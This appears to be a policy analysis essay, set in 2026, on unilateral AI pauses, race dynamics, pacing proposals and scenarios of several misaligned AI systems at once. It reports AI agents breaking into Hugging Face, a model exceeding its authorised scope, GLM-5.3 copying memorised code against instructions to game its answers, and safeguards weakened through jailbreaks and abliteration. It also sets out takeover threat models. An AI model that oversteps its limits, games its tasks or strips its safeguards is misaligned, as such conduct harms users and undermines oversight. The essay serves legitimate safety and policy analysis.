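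OpenAI's new safeguards also continue to use compute. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it monitors, and a rival without such monitoring could use that compute for research. Because this affects only part of OpenAI's compute, its overall progress should slow by a smaller percentage. If monitoring slowed its progress by 5%, an otherwise equally fast rival three months behind would need five years to catch up. Over a single year, OpenAI would lose about 18 days of its lead, less than it would have lost from the two pauses if all its training had stopped.

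## How followers limit what a frontier pause achieves

When the leading developer pauses, other developers keep working towards the capability it decided not to build. Its pause can delay that capability only until one of them builds it, even if the leader doesn't mind losing first place.

### The ceiling argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A dangerous capability arrives in the world when the first developer reaches it, whoever that is.
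2. At least one trailing developer is also trying to reach it, and would get there G months after the leader.
3. The leader's pause neither stops that developer nor slows it down.

It follows that a pause of P months delays the capability by P months or by G months, whichever is shorter:

delay = min(P, G)

Suppose the leader is about to finish a system that can run serious cyberattacks by itself, and its nearest follower needs four months to reach the same point. If the leader pauses for two months, the system arrives two months late. If it pauses for a year, the follower builds the system after four months, and the remaining eight months add no delay.

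G is the follower's catch-up time here because the leader is about to reach the capability. When the capability is further off, G is the time between the dates when the leader and the follower would reach it. If the leader needs three more months and the follower needs nine, the leader can delay the capability by at most six months, however long it pauses.

People who want AI to slow down also accept this argument. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare suggests that frontier developers might responsibly stop and investigate, but predicts that a single laboratory's pause would "accomplish little". It cites Anthropic's own admission that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". In *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, Paul Roetzer's consultancy SmarterX expects equally powerful open models within six to twelve months, which limits how much protection one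 company's pause can provide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

Some supporters of a pause reply that a short one wouldn't reach the ceiling. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies probably wouldn't catch up much during a short pause, and that the pause could open talks about global regulation. This is consistent with the formula, but a short pause produces only a short delay, so most of its value would have to come from the talks.

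### Which follower sets the ceiling

The ceiling depends on what the pause is meant to achieve. The lags researchers measured in 2026 give rough values for G, but a follower that speeds up will arrive sooner than its past lag suggests.

If the aim is to prevent anyone from building the first dangerously misaligned system, a pause by the leading developer can delay that system by no more than its lead over the nearest closed rival. In late May OpenAI was a little under three months ahead of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on Epoch's index, so its pause could have gained about three months at most. A pause by every American company could have gained at most six to eight months, which was how far Chinese developers trailed.

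Those figures may be too low because they count from release dates. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert guesses that Z.ai releases its models days after finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If he is right, deciding not to train a model could delay the capability by a few months more than the published lags suggest.

If the aim is to keep people from getting a dangerous capability without safeguards, a pause can gain at most the time open-weight models take to catch up, which is about six to eight months for general ability and four to seven for cyber skills. It may gain nothing, because open-weight developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot publish their weights on dates that depend on their own work. If the leader would have sold its model with safeguards that hold, unprotected copies appear on the same date whether or not it pauses. The pause helps only if the leader's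 safeguards would have failed, someone would have stolen its weights, or the open-weight developers need its help.

A pause can shorten the time defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models. If an open-weight model will arrive in six months, defenders have six months to use the leader's model if they get it today, but only two if the leader first pauses for four months. Defenders can also prepare without the newest model, for example by updating old software, but if the threat is coming anyway, a restricted release helps them more than a pause does.

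### Models that developers held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2* reports that Anthropic planned to include more than 40 organisations besides the launch partners and offered $100 million in free use. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

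The first claims that open models had caught up came within weeks. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, gave eight models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the flaw, including a small open-weight model. But Fort had chosen the code for them, and recognising a flaw is much easier than searching a whole operating system for it and writing a working attack. In July, Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

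Rivals with closed models moved faster than Anthropic had expected. By mid-July, just over three months after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI restricted its most powerful cyber functions too.

Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Anthropic's researchers then ran the model on ExploitBench. It built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. On this test, an open-weight model matched the restricted one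 in less than five months, even counting the two-week delay.

Two other results make GLM-5.3 look further behind. On Epoch's cyber index, it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview. It also completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

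Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests. When its researchers planted flaws in open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Memory may also have helped on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome, although closed models remember code too. But memory can't explain everything, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

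Anthropic's head start was shorter than it had expected. Its own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and concedes that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic has some reason to emphasise how dangerous a competitor's model is, but being matched quickly also makes its own restricted model look less special.

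OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. If Epoch's cyber lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model should match those capabilities in March or early April 2027. If GLM-5.3's quick match with Mythos Preview is a better guide, one could do so by late January. Outsiders will find it hard to know when this has happened because they can't test the restricted capabilities.

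OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Without public scores, outsiders can't calculate how soon a rival will match it. Withholding it also does little to reduce the danger from a misaligned system inside the company, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during testing.

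### How much followers slow down when the leader stops

The most doubtful premise of the ceiling argument is that a pause by the leader doesn't slow its followers. According to another Lawfare article, knowledge leaks so easily that a leader that accelerates often speeds up its competitors too. If so, a pause by the leader should slow them down.

Let d be the share of a follower's speed that it loses when the leader stops. With a gap of g points and a speed of v points a month, G = g ÷ v. After the leader stops, the follower's speed falls to v(1 − d), and the ceiling becomes

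g ÷ (v(1 − d)) = G ÷ (1 − d)

If G is four months and followers lose half their speed, the ceiling rises to eight months. The effect is small when d is small and grows quickly as d approaches 1:

| Share of speed lost (d) | Closed rival, G = 3 months | Open-weight cyber skills, G = 4 | Open-weight cyber skills, G = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
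| 0.75 | 12 | 16 | 28 |

If d were 1, followers would never arrive, and the leader could pause for as long as it liked. A simplified view described in mtslive's *America First* implies something close to this. In that view, American laboratories push the frontier forward and Chinese laboratories distil the American models into open-weight fast followers.

The effect of a pause on followers depends on what the leader stops doing. If it stops training new models but keeps selling its best one, followers can still learn from that model's answers until they reach its level. They lose only the help they would have had from its successors, so d should be low while they catch up. If the leader also withholds its best model, they can no longer learn from that model either. Help that followers already have can outlast a pause. In Lawfare's own example, Google published the transformer design in 2017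 and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, which Google couldn't have prevented by pausing afterwards.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that d could be large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it never gained full control of the target system in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so Moonshot couldn't have learned those skills from Claude's answers. If so, a follower falls behind in the skills it can't learn from a leader's model. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills.

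GLM-5.3 is some evidence that trailing developers could keep improving during a frontier pause. Z.ai had no public access to Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on complete exploits. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to much more post-training, with more varied tasks and more compute. Lambert thinks that distillation can't replace this kind of training. Interconnects also reports that American data companies now sell Chinese developers the practice environments it requires, which they could still buy if a frontier laboratory paused.

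That doesn't rule out distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If it's true, GLM-5.3 benefited indirectly from those models. Z.ai could also learn from other companies' released models while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself.

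The main reason to expect a low d when only one company pauses is that followers still get help from the other frontier companies. Suppose half of followers' speed comes from three frontier companies in equal parts. If only one stops helping them, followers lose a sixth of their speed, and a four-month ceiling rises to just 4.8 months. They lose less if they can get the same help from the other two. If all three paused, the ceiling would double to eight months.

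Followers could also speed up, which would make d negative. A paused company may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and Lambert thinks user data could become more important as models help improve their successors. If followers sped up by 20%, a four-month ceiling would fall to about 3.3 months. Nobody has measured d, but for a pause by one company, a value between 0 and 0.25 fits the evidence of 2026 better than 0.5, and would raise the ceiling by at most a third.

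A pause doesn't give defenders more time to prepare, even if followers slow down too. If followers move at half speed during a four-month pause and then return to full speed, the open-weight model arrives two months later than it would have, but defenders also get the leader's model four months later, so they have two months less to prepare.

### What lasts after followers catch up

A pause can do more than cause delay. If a leader uses the time to find a better alignment method and publishes it, others can still use it after the lead is gone. Project Glasswing did something similar for software. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its users have installed the update, the flaw stays fixed no matter which models attackers get later.

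A security fix protects users only after they receive it. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Published fixes can therefore also help attackers who act on them faster than developers can distribute them.

Shared safety methods also work only if followers use them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, which failed against the Claude models that had safeguards. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, screens requests and monitors the model's reasoning on its own service, but it can't do that on downloaded copies. Improvements to a model's goals would remain in those copies, and most users would have no reason to remove them, but restrictions are more fragile because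 some users do have a reason to remove them.

A frontier pause could still reduce risk, because the follower's system may be less dangerous than the one the leader didn't build. Lambert thinks that GLM-5.3 is narrower than the best American models, and Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts. A trailing developer also has fewer chips, so fewer copies of its system could run at once in a takeover attempt.

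A trailing model's unreliability is less reassuring for misuse, because attackers can run the model many times and open models are cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A weaker model can also be worse behaved. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway to get correct answers. If the follower is less careful than the leader, a pause could make the first dangerous system worse by letting the follower build it.

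Open-weight developers might also decide to stop publishing, which could keep unprotected copies out of circulation for longer. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing its weights is a small sign that they might. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, who believes it is the first time a Chinese laboratory has publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. But Z.ai still published the weights, and two weeks add little to a lag of several months.

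One company's restraint also isn't enough, because the most capable developer that still publishes its weights determines how capable open models can be. If Z.ai kept its weights private, Moonshot or another developer would take its place a little later. Governments could require more restraint, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk doesn't seem to cover open models.

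Publication is also irreversible. AISI points out that the developer can no longer recall the copies, monitor how people use the model, ban users or repair its safeguards. Before publishing, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with a technique called abliteration, and the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks.

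The two kinds of ceiling differ in what can be done after a follower reaches a dangerous capability. Governments or a closed rival itself can still restrict the rival's model, but later pauses can't recall a published open-weight model and can only slow the next one. That makes the months before publication more valuable, since they are the last in which anyone can prevent the release.

The damage may still shrink with time. A published model doesn't become more capable unless users improve it, while defenders get better tools. Defenders can also use the open model, as Hugging Face did when GLM-5.2 helped it defend itself after OpenAI's models broke in. AISI also credits open weights with letting people run models privately and do safety research that needs access to the parameters. The balance of benefit and danger depends on whether defenders can repair their systems faster than attackers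 learn to use the model. The unshipped Firefox fixes suggest that they often can't yet.

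## Racing, pausing from behind and agreed slowdowns

A pause by the leader provides far more time if its followers also pause. Whether a follower would pause depends on what it expects to gain by continuing, and a close follower has more to gain than a distant one.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. It uses these quantities:

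- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. The model draws it at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is its enmity towards other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

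The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, even the least skilled team beats a completely safe team by taking no precautions. If μ is 4, a weak team usually can't make up for its lack of skill by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team would do better by changing its safety level alone. It depends on what the teams know about one another:

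| What each team knows | Safety level of the winning team |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ ÷ (e × n) |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (e × n − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ ÷ e |

Δ is the top team's lead over the second team, and any answer above 1 means complete safety.

The last row comes from the second team's choice between competing and letting the leader win. Suppose the leader picks safety level s. The second team can win by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to compete as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

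When all the teams know how far along the others are, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%. Halving the enmity instead lowers it to 20%, because the second team is less willing to gamble.

### What makes the race more dangerous

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2:

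| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the chance of disaster or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually raises it too, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

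The weight of skill, μ, has the largest effect. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 83% when μ is 0.5 to 33% when it is 2 and 8% when it is 4. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity, for example through shared projects and mergers.

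In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, information surprisingly makes the race more dangerous, and the race is safest when no team knows even its own capability. They thought AI researchers were effectively in that position at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. By 2026, public benchmarks had moved developers much closer to the setting where every team knows every team's capability, except for unreleased models.

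However, when enmity is low and μ is small, the race is safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own, so hiding progress isn't always safer. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

Each team's capability is fixed in the model, so no team can catch up, copy a rival or steal its weights. The model also assumes that all teams draw their capability from the same range and feel the same enmity towards each other. In reality, an American company may feel very differently about losing to another American company than about losing to a Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues mention some of these simplifications, but thought the model was still useful.

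A race model in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and second place has no value in itself, leaves out open-weight developers, who can spread a dangerous capability months after someone else reaches it.

In the model, safety also always slows development. In practice, a safety lapse can cause delays too, as happened when OpenAI paused training twice in 2026.

The teams in the model also agree on how much danger remains at a given level of safety, whereas real developers disagree about this more than almost anything else. A developer that thinks alignment is easy will regard a fast, lightly tested project as fairly safe and see little reason to stop.

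### Pausing from behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is going to lose still makes the outcome more dangerous, because the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore suggests that the laggard should pause. A laggard that can't win whatever it does might as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful. Once the leader sees that nobody is chasing it, it can pause too.

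This makes sense for the laggard if:

- it is nearly certain to lose however hard it races
- a pause would noticeably lower the risk of an AI takeover
- it would rather see the leader win than an AI takeover
- coming second brings it little. If defence is easier than attack and progress is gradual, a second-best superintelligence could still be very valuable.

The leader needs to be able to see that the laggard has really stopped. It also needs to be far enough ahead to win if the laggard starts again, and to think the lower risk is worth the months it gives up.

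Suppose the risk of a takeover is 30% if both race and 15% if both pause. The laggard values its own win at 1, the leader's win at 0.5 and a takeover at 0, and it has a 5% chance of overtaking the leader if they race. Then:

value of racing = 0.70 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.37

value of pausing = 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.43

The laggard should pause, provided that it expects the leader to follow. Racing becomes the better choice once its chance of overtaking is above about 21%. In general that break-even chance is

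v × (r − q) ÷ ((1 − r) × (1 − v))

where v is the value the laggard puts on the leader's win, r is the takeover risk if both race and q is the risk if both pause.

The break-even point depends heavily on v, the value the laggard places on the leader's win, which equals 1 − e in the race model. A laggard with v = 0.25 should race if it has more than a 7% chance, while one with v = 0.8 should race only if its chance is above 86%. A laggard that would prefer a takeover to the leader's victory should always race.

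The choice also depends on how much the pause lowers the risk. If it lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%, the break-even chance falls to about 4%, and the laggard with a 5% chance should race after all.

### Why a narrow gap favours racing

The laggard's chance of overtaking depends on how far behind it is. As an illustration, suppose the laggard expects to finish some number of months after the leader, but the difference could easily be four months more or less (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four months). Pausing is worth 0.43 whatever the gap is:

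| Expected gap | Chance of overtaking | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2% | 0.36 | pause |
| 6 months | 7% | 0.37 | pause |
| 4 months | 16% | 0.41 | pause |
| 2 months | 31% | 0.46 | race |
| 1 month | 40% | 0.49 | race |

The switch from racing to pausing comes at a gap of about 3.2 months. On these numbers, a Chinese developer six to eight months behind should pause, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were a little under three months behind OpenAI in May 2026, should race.

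The four-month uncertainty is a guess, though, and the answer is sensitive to it. If it were eight months, the switch would come at a gap of 6.3 months and a Chinese developer might race too. Automated research probably adds to the uncertainty, since one good idea could be worth many months of progress.

A leader can make a laggard give up by getting further ahead, but racing to do so makes the world more dangerous if the laggard doesn't stop. Restricting the laggard's chips would widen the gap without that danger. *Pause from behind losing heroically* recommends pausing from behind only in a desperate situation where a dangerous race is already under way, partly because it would leave the winner with a lot of power.

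With the same values, once the laggard has stopped, the leader gets 0.70 if it races on and 0.85 if it pauses too. If the leader pauses but the laggard secretly restarts and wins, with a 30% risk of takeover, the leader gets 0.35. Pausing is still the better choice if the leader thinks the chance of the laggard secretly restarting and winning is below 30%.

The laggard would be tempted to break its promise to stop, because if it resumes and wins while the leader is paused and doesn't notice, it gets 0.70 instead of 0.43. The promise is therefore believable only if the leader can watch the laggard and restart in time. The leader can't currently do either very well, because developers don't know what their rivals are training.

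With more than two developers, everyone behind the leader has to stop, which is much harder to arrange. A note added to the post on 24 May 2026 withdraws most of its argument. The argument had assumed that AI would improve smoothly enough for the two sides to react to each other, and that a short pause would greatly improve safety. The second assumption now looks weaker. A pause that barely lowers the risk isn't worth losing the race for, as the 27% case shows.

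### Agreement instead of a lead

When a trailing developer pauses voluntarily, both sides remain uncertain about each other. An agreement that each side can verify removes much of that uncertainty. If all developers slow down together, the size of the lead no longer limits how long the slowdown can last.

Lifland (2026) and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he gives this as the main reason to want a deal with China.

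*AI 2040: Plan A* describes such a deal, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal relies on each government being able to verify that the other is following the rules.

The rules allow the number of chips to keep growing, which drives most of the progress, but the two governments deliberately slow the discovery of better algorithms. Researchers have to make their discoveries public, so neither country can build up a secret lead in algorithms.

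One objection to the deal is that it will probably collapse eventually and the race will start again. Supporters can answer that the deal is meant to let alignment research get ahead of capabilities, and that people will keep what they have learned after it ends. Even a four-year deal would last six to eight times as long as the measured American lead over China.

But a collapse under Plan A could be unusually dangerous. Both countries would have far more chips than they do now, and many algorithmic improvements would remain undiscovered because nobody had been allowed to look for them. A few easy discoveries could make AI much more capable very quickly. One alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

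Other critics worry about laboratories too small for the rules to cover. Governments can find a giant data centre fairly easily, but a small team might discover a method so efficient that it doesn't need one. The AI Futures Project usually answers that the plan slows algorithmic research too. Most algorithmic improvements also seem to take a lot of compute to find and use, and one sympathetic reader estimated that about 90% do.

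Inspecting large data centres becomes a weaker way to enforce an agreed slowdown as the years pass. The compute needed for a given capability currently falls by something like tenfold a year. Even if the agreement slowed this to a halving every year, a system that needed a giant data centre at the start would need about a thousandth of that compute after ten years. Governments would have to keep lowering the size threshold for inspection, and some laboratories exempt in the first year would be covered by the final year.

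A stricter version would stop researchers from publishing or sharing new methods at all. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also make verification harder, because if only the two governments knew about a very efficient method, each could run dangerous systems on a few chips without the other finding out.

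### The calls to pace the frontier

According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear, in one country or everywhere. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious US regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start in the US, partly because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had weaker American models to distil and steal.

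ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind the United States, and that it would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. It compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. On this estimate, following closely roughly halves China's lag, which suggests that a national slowdown would hold Chinese developers back more than a pause by one company would.

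ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead, while Lifland thinks an international deal will probably be necessary. These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern slowdowns of different lengths. A fourteen-month lead might allow a modest slowdown, but not one lasting the many years Lifland wants.

In September Anthropic's chief executive joined the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

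Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law.
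3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account that those governments might cheat in secret.

He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

That is less time than Lifland thinks necessary, but more than a leader has. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's later estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and rarely more than a few months apart from one another. Even Amodei's target would therefore use up the whole lead over China unless China slowed down too.

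### What had followed by December

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described a "fragile consensus" on pacing in Washington and San Francisco in November, but complained that nobody knew how it would work in practice. He prefers pacing to a pause, which he thinks would be a blunder if development later resumed in a worse position.

The most specific plan came from Larsen and Dean (2026), who also co-wrote *AI 2040*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies disclose what they use their chips for and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then have to move chips from capabilities research to work such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which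 AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

A year is longer than China's current lag. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, a cap on American developers alone would use up nearly all of the 13–14 month lead, and Chinese developers would keep benefiting from drafting behind them for a while. ChinaTalk still expects compute restrictions to use up only part of the lead, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of the chips shrinks the lead less than it seems to. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement, such as Plan A or the stricter Plan S, written by MIRI.

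Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors.

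Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 employees from capabilities teams to alignment and security.

Lifland's group estimated how much each of these measures would delay dangerous AI:

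| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for every model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The group estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei called the same postponement "very substantial". The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while the big training run waits, so the run starts late but uses better methods. The model behind these figures has wide uncertainty, but if they are roughly right, the postponement did very little to weaken Anthropic's position or to delay dangerous capabilities.

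Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. A verified agreement would address only the first reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, in order to protect trade secrets.

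Others objected to the law itself. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that the leading companies would end up writing the rules.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring the thresholds partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own figures.

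The company complained that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The leader in the pause-from-behind argument has the same difficulty. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't identify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI calculates its perplexity with internal code, so outsiders can't verify it, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Without verification, publishing the figures would let rivals see roughly how close they are but give them little assurance that anyone will stop, a dangerous combination in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

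The US and Chinese governments made less progress. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline lets each side warn the other about an accident, but not check what the other is training. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to prepare that kind of verification.

*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes how the United States and China might reach a deal without having prepared for one. After a scramble of two to four weeks, they would agree to an interim deal, possibly with strict requirements on data centres above a certain size. This would give them about three months to negotiate a better one. If the requirements applied to every large data centre in both countries, no developer would have to give up its own lead for the delay.

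## Several misaligned systems at once

When the leading developer is only slightly ahead, other developers soon build dangerous AI systems too. How many of these exist by the time the first system is ready to take control depends on how far behind the other developers are and how long the first system needs to prepare.

Suppose the first system needs three months to take over. A rival developer one month behind will have a comparable system for the last two of those months, while a rival six months behind won't have one in time. With the gaps measured in late May 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (84 days behind OpenAI) would have one just before the three months ended, Meta (112 days) would be a few weeks late, and the Chinese developers would be months late. If the first system needed nine months, all of these developers would have comparable systems before it finished, and an open-weight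 developer might have published one.

Systems that seem comparable may still be very unequal if AI is doing much of the research, because even a one-month gap can then equal years of ordinary progress.

One company can also have several systems with different goals. Developers replace their models often, and a new version may have different goals, which would give the old one a reason to treat it as a threat. Copies of a single model presumably share its goals, so 100,000 copies count as one system here.

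### The arithmetic for three systems

Suppose three developers each have a powerful system, and each system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the three chances are independent, then:

at least one misaligned = 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

all three misaligned = 0.2³ = 0.8%

If the systems always fail together, either all three are misaligned or none is, and both figures are 20%. Real systems are probably somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that the systems share one fate half the time and fail independently otherwise:

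| Outcome | Independent | In between | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None misaligned | 51.2% | 65.6% | 80% |
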